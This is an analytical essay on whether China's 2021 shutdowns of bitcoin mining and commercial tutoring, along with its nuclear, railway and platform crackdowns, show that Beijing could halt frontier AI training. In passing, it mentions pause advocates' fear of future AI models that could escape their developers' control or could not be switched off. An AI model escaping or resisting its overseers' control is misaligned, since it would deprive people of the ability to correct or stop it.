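# Why halting disfavored industries differs from halting a strategic technology like frontier AI

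## What China shut down in 2021 and what halting frontier AI would mean

In 2021 the Chinese government shut down two industries within months, bitcoin mining and for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers around the clock to earn new units of the digital currency. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have since inferred that a state that could do this could also shut down the companies that build the most capable AI models.

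Others reply that China's leaders were content to lose mining and tutoring, whereas they have named AI a national priority and are competing with the United States to develop it. Defenders of the comparison point out that Beijing has also cracked down on companies it valued, such as the big internet platforms. Still others think a ban on AI work would fail even if the leadership wanted one. The dispute is about a strict halt, meaning a state order that stops an activity rather than slowing it, licensing it or limiting how people use its products.

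### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin has no central bank. Its users record their transactions in a shared public ledger, in batches called blocks, and operators of mining machines compete to add the next block. A machine attaches an arbitrary number to a proposed block, runs the result through a mathematical function and checks whether the output meets a target. If it doesn't, the machine changes the number and tries again. The first operator to hit the target receives newly created bitcoins. Since there is no shortcut, an operator's income depends on how many guesses its machines make per second, called the hashrate. Its main running cost is electricity.

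So miners went where power was cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) traces a yearly migration using location data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In 2020, the share of Chinese mining in Sichuan, a province rich in hydropower, rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak. Over the same months, the share in Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal power, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

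China's central government issued its order to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" at a meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee, a body of the State Council, China's cabinet, on 21 May 2021. Vice-Premier Liu He chaired the meeting. In the official account, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), the order is a single clause at the end of a sentence about financial risk, after the reform of small banks. The account includes no deadline, no penalty and no instruction on who should carry out the order.

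Provincial governments decided how to do that themselves and moved at different speeds. Inner Mongolia had just opened a platform for the public to report mines, and within days of the meeting it proposed tough penalties for companies involved in mining, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). On 9 June, Qinghai's industry regulator ordered every mine in the province to close and banned new ones, according to Caixin's *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines* (2021). Officials in Xinjiang told miners in one industrial hub to shut down. Yunnan acted only against miners who bought power outside the state grid, a step that Fortune (2021) noted would make it easier to cut them off later.

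The crackdown then reached Sichuan, where many miners had expected to survive because they used hydropower rather than coal. The province listed 26 projects for closure, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). Provincial authorities told the state electricity companies to inspect their customers and immediately cut off any mine they found, and told local governments to search their areas for others, according to a syndicated news report, *China's cryptocurrency-mining crackdown spreads to Sichuan*. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites Chinese media reports that the power to every mine in the province went off at midnight on Sunday, 20 June. That was early in the rainy season, when miners would normally have been moving their machines in.

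National rules came after most of the large mines had already shut down. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's central economic planning agency, and ten other central bodies published a notice on 24 September, dated 3 September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) summarized the terms. The agencies prohibited new mining projects, forbade power companies to supply miners and cut off fiscal and financial support for new ventures. They also made banning new mines part of how the state assesses local governments on saving energy, which gave local officials a personal reason to comply. Existing mines had to close on a timetable. The notice ranks below a law or a regulation, but Chinese courts have backed it by refusing to enforce mining contracts.

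In the mining order, the agencies told officials to distinguish mining from blockchain (the ledger technology beneath bitcoin), big data and cloud computing. Companies train AI models in the same kind of data center that cloud businesses use, so the order exempted the facilities that a halt of AI would have to cover.

Drawing that line took continued work. Ouyang (2021) reported in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* that Meng Wei, a spokeswoman for the planning agency, said in November 2021 that it would now focus on industrial-scale mining and on mining by state-owned entities, which suggests that some of them were still mining. The following year the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) issued a notice, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, telling the city's data-center operators to search their premises for miners and sign a pledge not to take part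 in mining. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and marks against their public credit record.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) put China's share of world mining at 75.53% in September 2019 and at effectively zero by the end of August 2021. People who cite the mining halt often attribute that whole fall to it, but China's share had already slipped to 46% by April 2021, before the halt, so the order can account only for the fall after that. The world's hashrate still dropped by 38% in June 2021, and Rauchs inferred that Chinese miners had stopped more or less simultaneously. Much of the lost capacity then reappeared abroad, above all in the United States, and by the end of the year the world total had almost fully recovered.

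The figure of zero is less certain, because the Cambridge researchers estimated it from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and split the rewards, that represented only about 37% of the network. The pools located their members by internet connection, so a miner in China who routed traffic through a foreign server was left out of the Chinese total. Half a year later, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) partly corrected this picture, reporting that China's share rose from zero in August 2021 to 22.29% in September. The center's researchers thought it unlikely that anyone could rebuild on that scale in a month. They argued that many miners had probably never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign connections during the summer and then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones, which are faster and therefore more profitable.

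The mining halt ended open, industrial mining on the public grid and China's dominance of the business, but scattered, hidden mining has continued for five years. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimated China's share in mid-2026 at 12.2%, the third largest in the world, and attributed its recent decline partly to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported, citing equipment suppliers, that new machines were going to Xinjiang, often to sites off the grid. These are trade sources, and Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that Luxor's estimates blend pool data with machine sales and software use, so the Cambridge and Luxor figures do not form one continuous series.

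| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 (before the halt) | 46% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | effectively zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Mid-2026 (different method) | 12.2% | Philpot |

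### School tutoring

On 21 May 2021, the same day as the mining order, China's leader, Xi Jinping, chaired a meeting of the Communist Party's commission on reform that adopted the tutoring order. China's Ministry of Education (2021) gives this date in a public Q&A, *坚决贯彻中央决策部署 深入推进“双减”工作*. The general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council released the order on 24 July, titled in English *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). Chinese speakers call the policy "double reduction", after the burdens of homework and off-campus training. "Opinions" is a standard name for a policy directive in China, and local governments do not treat it as advice.

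The directive restricts, but does not outlaw, tutoring for pupils in the nine years of compulsory schooling, primary and junior high. Local governments may no longer approve new companies that teach school subjects to these pupils, and existing companies must register as non-profit organizations. They may not list on a stock exchange, and foreign investors may not hold stakes in them. Online providers need new official approval, and the state sets guide prices.

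The limits on teaching hours hurt at least as much. Tutors may not teach school subjects on weekends, public holidays or school vacations, when children are free. Businesses could still teach sports, art and other hobbies. A mother in Beijing told the student newspaper 21st Century (*Taking the pressure off*) that she had looked for a summer English course for her eight-year-old and ended up with swimming lessons. The leadership wanted families to feel a lighter burden within one year and a marked improvement within three.

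Shares in New Oriental and TAL Education, two of the largest tutoring companies listed in New York, lost more than half their value on 23 July as word of the non-profit rule spread. New Oriental stopped teaching school subjects to children of compulsory school age, and its founder, Yu Minhong, wrote the following January that it had dismissed 60,000 people. In early 2022 the Education Ministry counted fewer than 10,000 companies still teaching school subjects in person, down from about 124,000.

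The crackdown shut down almost all of the commercial tutoring industry, which has not come back in its old form, but it was much less effective at stopping tutoring itself. Parents still had to get their children through the entrance examination for senior high school, and some tutors went on teaching privately for cash. The ministry's count does not include them because it covers registered companies. In 2023 the ministry issued penalty rules that mention lessons in apartments, hotels and cafés, and tutoring sold as consulting or housekeeping, which suggests that tutors were using these methods to avoid the ban.

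### What an order to halt AI would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training their successors. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyze documents, unlike a program that only recognizes faces or only plays chess. A frontier model this year may be ordinary next year, so an order halting frontier AI would have to cover a changing set of models.

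Training a frontier AI model and deploying it are separate activities. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's outputs. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is essentially a very large file of numbers. Deployment means putting the finished model to use. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or publish it so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Once the file is published, neither the company nor the state can recall the copies.

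"Halting AI" could therefore mean at least three different orders:

- **Stopping training.** Developers may not build models more capable than those that exist. Existing models stay in service, and people go on using them. The difficulty lies in saying what counts as "more capable". Officials could set a limit on the computing power that goes into a model, or test what a model can do, and developers can also improve an old model with modest extra training.
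- **Stopping releases.** Developers may keep training but may not offer new models to the public. The company that built a model, or the state, could still use it internally.
- **Stopping use.** Companies, offices and individuals must switch off models they already have. This would reach furthest into the economy, and published models would make it the hardest to police.

The dispute over China is mainly about training. People who want a halt mostly fear future models that could escape their developers' control or give whoever holds them a dangerous advantage. Banning releases would do little about that, because a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it. Banning use would give up benefits that few of these people object to.

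This weakens the analogy with 2021. Miners and tutoring companies lost existing businesses, whereas AI companies under a training halt would keep their current products and lose future ones. The immediate cost would be smaller, but the leadership would be giving up something whose value nobody can yet measure. Violations would also be harder to identify. Bitcoin rigs are built for one job, so an inspector inside a warehouse full of them can easily tell what it is for. AI chips both train models and run finished ones, so finding a hall of them would not be enough to establish a violation.

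### Political will and state capacity

Political will is the readiness of those in power to order a halt, accept the losses it causes and keep it in force. Announcing a ban requires only the readiness to order it. Some local governments in the mining regions had courted cryptocurrency miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity, so the central leadership had to be willing to override them, and to keep doing so after news coverage faded.

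State capacity is a state's ability to find an activity it has banned, stop it and prevent its return. China had ample capacity to shut down cryptocurrency mining in Sichuan because the miners bought their electricity from state-owned companies. A miner with a private generator, or a retired teacher tutoring two pupils at her kitchen table, is harder to find and stop.

It can be hard to tell whether a state lacks the ability or the will to enforce a ban fully. The cryptocurrency mining that survives in Xinjiang may be there because officials cannot find it, or because no senior official thinks the remainder is worth a serious search. Hashrate estimates fit both explanations, which have different implications for AI.

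## The argument that China halted only industries it did not value

People who reject the comparison between the 2021 halts and a halt of frontier AI start from what China's leaders thought of the industries they closed. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China's leaders regarded bitcoin mining and commercial tutoring as useless or harmful.
2. Halting them therefore cost the leadership little that it wanted.
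3. The leadership does want frontier AI, and is competing with the United States to develop it.
4. So the halts of 2021 do not show that China would halt frontier AI.

The argument is only that the halts to mining and tutoring are not good evidence that China would halt AI. Giving up industries it did not value does not show that China would give up one it does value, though it might still halt AI for some other reason.

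Official plans support the third premise. The current five-year plan mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. The first two premises are harder to check because they concern what leaders believed, and outsiders can see only their public statements and actions.

### Why officials turned against mining

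The agencies that issued China's national notice on virtual currency mining in September 2021 said that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy, Xinhua reported. They also said it did little for industry or for scientific and technological progress, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021).

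The following month, China's planning agency said it would add mining to its official list of industries to eliminate. Global Times' *China's top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry* (2021) linked this step to financial risk and to China's carbon emissions targets. The notice provided for higher electricity prices for businesses in that category.

The electricity used by cryptocurrency mining was a real concern. The South China Morning Post cited a projection, based on Cambridge data, that Chinese mining would emit 131 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, more than the steel-making city of Handan. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu argued for sending the power to factories instead, because shortages would disrupt supply chains and lead to job losses.

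But the agencies spared data centers for cloud computing and AI, which also use a lot of electricity. They would have had less reason to do so if electricity had been their only objection. Their low opinion of what miners produced seems to have mattered at least as much, which supports the first premise.

Officials also had financial reasons. Huanqiu objected in its commentary that anyone can trade cryptocurrencies anonymously and that nobody checks where the money came from. Hu (2025), in *Paradoxical Infrastructuring*, explains China's 2017 ban on cryptocurrency exchanges partly by the concern that money would leave the country. That concern fits mining too, because China limits how much its citizens can move abroad, and a miner can pay for electricity in yuan and earn an asset that sells for dollars anywhere in the world. However, Xinhua's summary of the 2021 notice does not include it.

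Some officials did value mining. Hu describes how the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, worked with a local company to attract foreign investment in mining. In 2017 the company agreed with a German partner to install more than 100,000 machines for mining ether, another cryptocurrency, and 60,000 for bitcoin, together worth more than a billion yuan. In 2021 the party's discipline commission investigated, and the secretary lost his post. The first premise therefore holds for the central leadership, which decided whether to halt mining.

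The central leadership may also have been wrong about mining. The University of Hong Kong's business school later published a column, *重启加密币挖矿 推进中国碳减排* ("Restart crypto mining to advance China's carbon reduction"), arguing that mining could support renewable energy and lower total emissions if electricity were priced sensibly. It also noted that American lawmakers had proposed a strategic bitcoin reserve. This doesn't undermine the first premise, which concerns only what the leaders believed. But "disfavored" describes an opinion that leaders can revise, though they have kept the ban so far.

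### Why officials turned against tutoring

In the July 2021 directive restricting tutoring, the party and the government said they wanted to reduce pupils' workload, parents' spending and parents' anxiety, and to restore the leading role of schools. Xi Jinping had said during a visit to Qinghai in June that schoolteachers should have primary responsibility for children's education, according to an article carried by Beijing Normal University.

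The directive also contains measures that have more to do with control than with children's fatigue. The General Offices told tutoring companies to strengthen their internal party organizations, ordered officials to supervise teaching materials, and barred companies that taught hobbies from offering foreign curricula.

Andy Xie, an economist based in Shanghai, gave this motive more weight in *The Trojan horse threat behind China's tutoring and tech crackdown* (2021). He wrote that private tutors might not share the party's priorities and that growing reliance on them was a long-term threat to its rule. He also thought tutoring fees were probably the biggest deterrent to having children after house prices. Commentators have often cited birth rates as a reason for the ban, but in the directive the leadership mentioned only the cost to families.

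The leadership halted tutoring because it judged that the harm outweighed the benefit, whereas the agencies thought mining was close to useless. Nobody in government claimed that children learned nothing from tutors, and the worry was partly that parents had come to depend on them too much.

This weakens the argument about AI, because an industry can be both valuable and harmful. An AI company could help the economy and also build something that frightens the leadership. Even if Beijing halts only what it regards as "useless or harmful", it could still halt AI. The argument works only if Beijing would not judge AI's harms to be greater than its benefits, and the tutoring case can't establish that.

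### What the five-year plan shows about timing

Governments often find reasons for a decision after they have made it. In this case, though, the leadership had put both industries under suspicion before it acted. China's government sets out its priorities in five-year plans, and it released the 14th, for 2021–2025, in the spring of 2021. Hofman (2021), in *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, lists the areas that the plan marked for regulation or containment:

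- internet platforms
- after-school tutoring
- agencies that supply temporary workers
- illegal financial activities
- speculation in property
- income from monopolies
- projects that use a lot of energy or produce high emissions

Tutoring appears by name, and mining fits under the last item. AI is not on the list.

The timing is good evidence that the official reasons were sincere. But the list is a poor guide to which industries Beijing would shut down. Internet platforms, at the top of the list, paid fines and stayed in business. The same plan also includes promises to "promote the healthy development of the sharing economy and the platform economy" and to expand consumer spending on education and training, according to the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

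In early 2021, industries that Chinese officials disfavored could expect pressure, but China halted only some of them. The claim that China halted only industries it disfavored may be right, but some other factor must explain why tutoring companies had to give up their profits while food-delivery companies didn't.

### The "hard tech" interpretation

The halts to mining and tutoring were part of a wider crackdown that began in late 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company founded by Jack Ma. Western newspapers described the crackdown as an attack on China's technology industry, but some commentators answered that Beijing was attacking only one kind of technology.

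The American economics blogger Noah Smith made this case in the summer of 2021 in *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* He pointed out that China's government was still backing Huawei, the telecommunications company, and investing heavily in semiconductors and AI, while the companies in trouble provided games, shopping and entertainment to consumers. He guessed that China's leaders judge an industry by what it adds to the country's military and geopolitical strength, and that they had decided consumer apps added too little to justify the engineers and capital they used. In an update, he suggested that the same theory helped to explain the tutoring ban.

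Hofman likewise thought Beijing wanted more semiconductors, new materials, new energy and aeronautics. He quoted Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, who said that "Xi doesn't care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster".

If Smith is right, the argument about AI becomes much stronger. Bitcoin mining and tutoring would be two cases of a general rule that Beijing sacrifices industries that do little for national power, and AI would be exempt. The rule would also explain why the leadership accepted the loss of China's dominance in mining, since bitcoin adds nothing to military strength.

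Dan Wang, a technology analyst living in Shanghai whose earlier letters Smith had relied on, agreed with part of this in his *2021 letter*. He wrote that Beijing had restrained internet companies but done nothing to hurt semiconductors or renewable energy, and had given those two industries tax breaks. But he thought the leadership was less interested in redirecting technology than in reducing the power of big platforms, partly to help smaller companies and partly to put large ones under political control.

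On Smith's account, an AI company is safe as long as the leadership thinks its work adds to national power. On Wang's, any company that grows large and independent could be a target, whatever it makes. Even then, the likely result would be a more obedient company rather than a halt to its research, because a government that wants control over a company has a reason to keep it running.

Smith offered some evidence from the stock market. Shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, were rising sharply, while shares in video game companies fell after official commentary called games "spiritual opium". He also noted that Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, had lost more money than Jack Ma, even though Pony Ma had deferred to the leadership and Jack Ma hadn't. Smith took this as a sign that the type of business mattered more than the owner's loyalty.

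This evidence is weak. Smith himself reported that the immediate cause of the rise in SMIC's share price seemed to be a rumor of a large order from Huawei. Two hand-picked price movements also can't separate the effect of government policy from everything else that moves share prices.

A proper test would be an event study. The researcher would list the dates of regulatory announcements in advance, sort companies into favored and unfavored industries, and compare their returns around those dates after subtracting the movement of the whole market. Even a clear result would show only what investors expected Beijing to do. The regulatory record is better evidence of political will, and it fitted Smith's account fairly well in 2021, when Beijing gave chipmakers tax breaks and fined platforms.

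It's less clear that AI was one of the technologies Beijing wanted. Smith said it was, but Hofman's examples did not include it. Neither did those of Nathaniel Taplin of the Wall Street Journal. Reason's *China's Big Tech Crackdown Shouldn't Be Cheered by Antitrust Fans* quotes him as naming microchips, batteries, robotics and advanced materials, which are all things that factories make.

Some of the Chinese companies that went on to build the best AI models, such as Alibaba, were among the targets of the crackdown. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's assault on tech will change China's trajectory* credited the industry under attack with helping China to leap into new fields, including AI, and said it could be the foundation of a challenge to American supremacy. If that is right, Beijing was willing to damage companies that mattered to its rivalry with the United States, and the industries it targeted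 cannot simply be classed as ones it did not value.

### Was halting tutoring really cheap?

A more direct objection to the second premise is that tutoring was a big business with customers in millions of middle-class homes. A government that cared about employment and the goodwill of urban parents had something to lose by halting it, as the mass dismissals at New Oriental showed.

The officials who wrote the directive seem to have expected it to be expensive and unpopular. They instructed the police to gather information, give early warning and deal with any incidents that threatened public order. They told financial regulators to prepare for companies that collapsed while holding parents' prepaid fees. Schools had to offer after-school care until at least the end of the normal working day, and provincial governments had to fund it.

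Still, parents differed from ordinary customers who lose a service, because a parent could pay for lessons every month and still be relieved if the government stopped everyone at once. In the official view, as Wang describes it, the Zhang family keeps feeling outspent by the Li family, and the Lis feel the same about the Zhangs. Each family buys tutoring because the others do. Places in good high schools are limited, so if every child gets an extra two hours of mathematics a week, no child moves up the ranking and every family is poorer. Xie called this wasteful churning, a translation of the Chinese word *neijuan*.

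That helps explain why the leadership could expect some gratitude from the people whose tutors it was taking away. It got less than it might have hoped, because demand for tutors survived the ban.

Some people compare AI development to the competition among Chinese families over private tutoring, because each company or country keeps going as long as the others do. But the Chinese government could order every family to stop, whereas some of the competing AI developers are in California, outside its authority. A halt that bound only Chinese developers would be like a tutoring ban that applied to only some families, who would have good reason to object.

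The objection to the second premise therefore partly succeeds. Halting tutoring eliminated many jobs, lost investors a lot of money and took considerable official effort. Supporters of the argument can replace the premise with the more accurate claim that China lost money and jobs by halting mining and tutoring, but the state lost little power.

With that change, the conclusion still follows, but the tutoring ban does show that the leadership will accept heavy private losses for a goal it cares about. Lost jobs and lower share prices would therefore be less of an obstacle to an AI halt in China than in a country where investors and employers can block a policy. A halt of training alone might even eliminate fewer jobs than the tutoring ban did. The remaining obstacle would be the loss of national power, and neither case from 2021 tested whether the leadership would accept that.

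### Blockchain and AI over the same years

Mining and tutoring have little in common with AI. Blockchain is a closer comparison because the Chinese state promoted it as an advanced technology over the same years. Hu studied blockchain and cryptocurrency together, using policy documents, state media, industry papers and the writing of cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

The government included blockchain in its five-year plan in 2016. In September 2017, months after the cabinet published a national plan for AI, the government banned cryptocurrency exchanges and coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling a new digital currency to the public. In January 2019 the internet regulator issued rules for blockchain services, warning that people could use the services to spread illegal information. In October 2019 Xi publicly endorsed blockchain as a national priority. Less than two years later,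 the government issued its order against cryptocurrency mining.

Officials consistently kept the forms of blockchain that they could supervise, such as shared databases in which only approved organizations may add records, and banned the ones that let strangers move money without permission. In the 14th Five-Year Plan, published two months before the mining order, the government still listed blockchain among the key industries of the digital economy, but specified the supervised kind and promised to improve oversight.

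AI was on the same list, but it also came first among the plan's frontier research fields, which did not include blockchain, so the two did not have equal standing. Hu calls AI the state's new approved frontier and suggests that officials found it easier to accept because it tends to concentrate data and decisions in the hands of whoever runs the system, whereas blockchain was designed to work without a central authority.

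This account rests on how people wrote and talked about the technologies. Hu cautions that Beijing's internal deliberations are too opaque for anyone to trace a decision to a single cause, but the sequence of bans and endorsements is public.

Both sides of the AI dispute can cite that record. Those who expect no halt can point out that the state banned what threatened its control over money, whereas AI developed by companies it supervises strengthens its control. Those who think a halt is possible can point to blockchain, where Xi's endorsement of the technology didn't stop the government from shutting down what was then its largest industrial use in China.

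Beijing could in principle divide AI in a similar way, promoting its use in factories, hospitals and offices while stopping companies from training more powerful models. Some official language would fit this division. In its proposal for the 2026–2030 plan, the party calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*.

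China would lose more by dividing AI than by dividing blockchain, though. A supervised database works well without bitcoin, but AI's usefulness in a factory depends on the quality of the model. Chinese factories would be using older models while their foreign competitors moved on to newer ones. The third premise is that the leadership wants AI, but the argument depends on how much the leadership wants the next generation of models, as opposed to wider use of the ones it already has.

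## The argument that Beijing also stops what it values

Beijing only partly wanted blockchain, but it has also acted against industries that it was building up at great expense. Five days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident, China stopped approving new reactors, although it was building more of them than any other country.

Cases like this support a different view of the 2021 halts, which is that China's leaders promote a technology because it strengthens the country and helps keep the Communist Party in power, and give it priority only as long as they believe it does. If they came to see frontier AI as a danger to the party or the public, its place in the five-year plan wouldn't protect it, and they could order a halt within weeks. People can hold this view without thinking that the leadership wants a halt now, as long as they think it could change its mind quickly.

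### Who thinks China could pause AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, campaigns against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He told CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that even if the United States didn't exist, the "Chinese government would have an incentive to not build it" because its leaders want to stay in control.

Tegmark supported this with a story about Elon Musk warning Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running China in place of the party. According to Tegmark, some of them had never thought about that, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. But Musk visited Beijing at the end of May 2023, and China's internet regulator had already published a draft of its rules for generative AI in April, so he may have influenced the final version but can't have prompted the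 rules.

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on training more powerful general models, makes a similar argument. It writes in its *FAQ* that a more controlling government has "even more reason to fear the uncontrollable and unpredictable impacts of AI". But it is asking for a treaty that would bind other countries too, so its argument is mainly about China stopping on condition that its rivals do.

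An anonymous commenter in an online discussion, *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?*, went further and thought that the party "could perma-pause AI unilaterally". The commenter meant that China could force the whole world to stop, but only if its leaders asked their best advisers to assess the danger, believed a frightening answer and made it their top priority. Another participant answered "Definitely not", arguing that even the United States could not keep the Taliban out of power in Afghanistan. That is a good objection to the idea that China could stop American developers, but it doesn't bear on whether China could stop its own.

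Others point to how fast China's government moves. In a reply to *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a Westerner who had done business in China recalled paying rent with shoeboxes full of banknotes, then watching the country go almost cashless practically overnight. The example is weak because people took up mobile payments for their own convenience, whereas a halt has to work against the wishes of the people it affects.

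The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) makes a more cautious version of this argument. It describes Beijing's approach to AI at the end of 2024 as more hands-off than one would expect given the stakes, but says this "could soon change" as AI's power became clearer.

Lao Mein, a skeptic writing from inside China, thought foreigners were reading far too much into official statements about AI risk. In Lao Mein's view, Beijing probably saw current AI as a threat to stability that regulation could handle, and otherwise "China wants to win". DMMF started a forum discussion by doubting that China would keep racing if Western companies stopped. One participant asked why leaders would feel threatened by an AGI they controlled, since AI already helps them keep power at home.

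By 2025 some people considered the question settled. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* listed the belief that the party is scared of AI among the failed predictions of people worried about AI, since Chinese companies had by then released some of the world's best open models. A defender of that belief replied that the party still valued stability and control, so China was unlikely to be the first to build an unsafe AGI. Progress on chatbots doesn't refute that, because a government may want excellent language models and still balk at something it couldn't switch off.

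What all of this lacks is evidence of how Beijing behaves when something it prizes begins to look dangerous. Four episodes supply some.

### New nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 China had 13 operating reactors and more than 25 under construction. Nuclear power supplied less than 2% of the country's electricity, and the government wanted much more of it, partly to burn less coal. The tsunami hit the Fukushima plant on 11 March. The next day Zhang Lijun, a deputy environment minister, said that China would not change its determination to develop nuclear power. On 14 March the national legislature adopted a five-year plan to start building 40 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, about 40 large reactors, by 2015.

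Two days later, at a meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, the State Council ordered safety inspections of every nuclear facility and suspended approvals of new plants until it had adopted a nuclear safety plan. The suspension included projects on which developers had already begun preparatory work. Reactors in service kept running, and builders kept working at sites that already had permission, as long as the work met safety standards.

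The inspections took about nine months. Inspectors judged the plants broadly safe but found weaknesses, including that some plants lacked guidelines for managing a severe accident. Operators improved flood defenses and bought mobile pumps and generators. On 24 October 2012, 19 months after the suspension, the State Council approved the safety plan and a new development plan, and new construction resumed within weeks.

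Nuclear approvals resumed under tighter rules. Until 2015 the State Council allowed only a few projects, all on the coast, and it required new reactors to meet the latest generation of safety standards. Inland sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, where preparatory work had begun before 2011, still had no reactors more than a decade later. The new plan called for 58 gigawatts in service by 2020, and China reached about 51. Approvals remained irregular for years, with none for conventional reactors from 2016 to 2018, and then settled at about ten a year from 2022 to 2025.

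Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that China could halt AI. The government stopped future plants but left existing ones running, much as a halt on AI training would stop future models but leave existing ones in service. It acted in response to an accident in another country, before anyone in China was harmed. It also made the suspension conditional on safety. Similarly, PauseAI wants its ban to last until people know how to build provably safe powerful AI.

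The condition is also the weakest point of the comparison. Engineers soon understood that the flood at Fukushima had knocked out the backup power for the cooling pumps, and they knew how to guard against such a failure. Nobody has a comparable list of fixes for an AI system that might escape its developers' control. Wen could expect the nuclear suspension to end in a year or two, but a leader who halted AI training on safety grounds would not know when the danger would be over.

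### Railways after the Wenzhou crash

High-speed rail was a showpiece for China, which had built the world's longest network in a few years. On 30 June 2011 it opened the line from Beijing to Shanghai, in time for the Communist Party's 90th anniversary. On 23 July, near Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into the back of another that had stopped after lightning damaged the signaling equipment. Several carriages fell from a viaduct. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

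Public anger quickly turned to the railway ministry, whose workers had buried part of the wreckage at the site. People online accused the ministry of hiding evidence. The party therefore faced both a safety problem and a loss of trust, in an industry it had held up as proof of its competence.

On 10 August, 18 days after the crash, the State Council suspended approval of new railway projects and ordered a reassessment of approved projects that hadn't started construction. It also ordered inspections of high-speed lines and lower speeds on new ones. The railway ministry ran lines designed for 350 km/h at 300, and lines designed for 250 km/h at 200. Trains kept running and construction continued on many lines, though investment in railways fell from about 840 billion yuan in 2010 to about 590 billion in 2011.

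The crash can't explain all of this. In February 2011 the party removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, in a corruption investigation. His successor announced in April that trains on the main lines would run at no more than 300 km/h from July, so some of the speed cuts attributed to Wenzhou were already under way. The ministry was also deep in debt and having trouble borrowing, which would have slowed construction anyway.

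The State Council never announced a clear end to the suspension. It probably lasted less than a year, since the ministry raised its investment target several times during 2012 and the Beijing–Guangzhou line opened in full that December. The speed limit lasted longer. Trains didn't return to 350 km/h until September 2017, at first only on the Beijing–Shanghai line. The ministry itself suffered most, as the government broke it up in 2013. By the end of 2024 the high-speed network had grown from about 8,000 km to about 48,000 km.

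The government still appeared to want high-speed rail. It was prepared to slow the program for a while to get trains that didn't crash, run by an organization it could trust.

### Platform companies, from Ant to Didi

The crackdown on internet platforms lasted longer and covered more companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, places it between a period of few rules and massive investment, from 2017 to early 2020, and a period starting in 2022 in which Beijing loosened its restrictions. The leadership both valued and distrusted the platforms, as the five-year plan had shown.

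The crackdown began with Jack Ma's Ant Group. On 24 October 2020 Ma criticized China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 3 November, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, which would have raised about $34 billion and been the largest in history. The Wire China links the decision to Ma's public challenge. Regulators were also worried that Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. They had published draft rules for online lending the day before the suspension.

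Other regulators followed. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021, the internet regulator opened a security review, barred the company from registering new users and soon ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi withdrew from the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. From the end of July 2021 until April 2022, regulators approved no new video games.

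Few of these measures were halts. Ant's payment app kept working, Alibaba kept selling, and people who already had Didi's app could still order a car. The outright stops applied to Ant's listing, new Didi registrations and the approval of new games, each a narrow part of a business that otherwise continued.

Most of the stops ended, though Ant has never listed. Didi could register new users again from January 2023, after 18 months, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and other business leaders to a meeting to encourage private companies. The effect on behavior may have outlasted the rules. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter on technology and politics, describes games as permanently hobbled and says that investors won't commit large sums unless they are sure the government approves.

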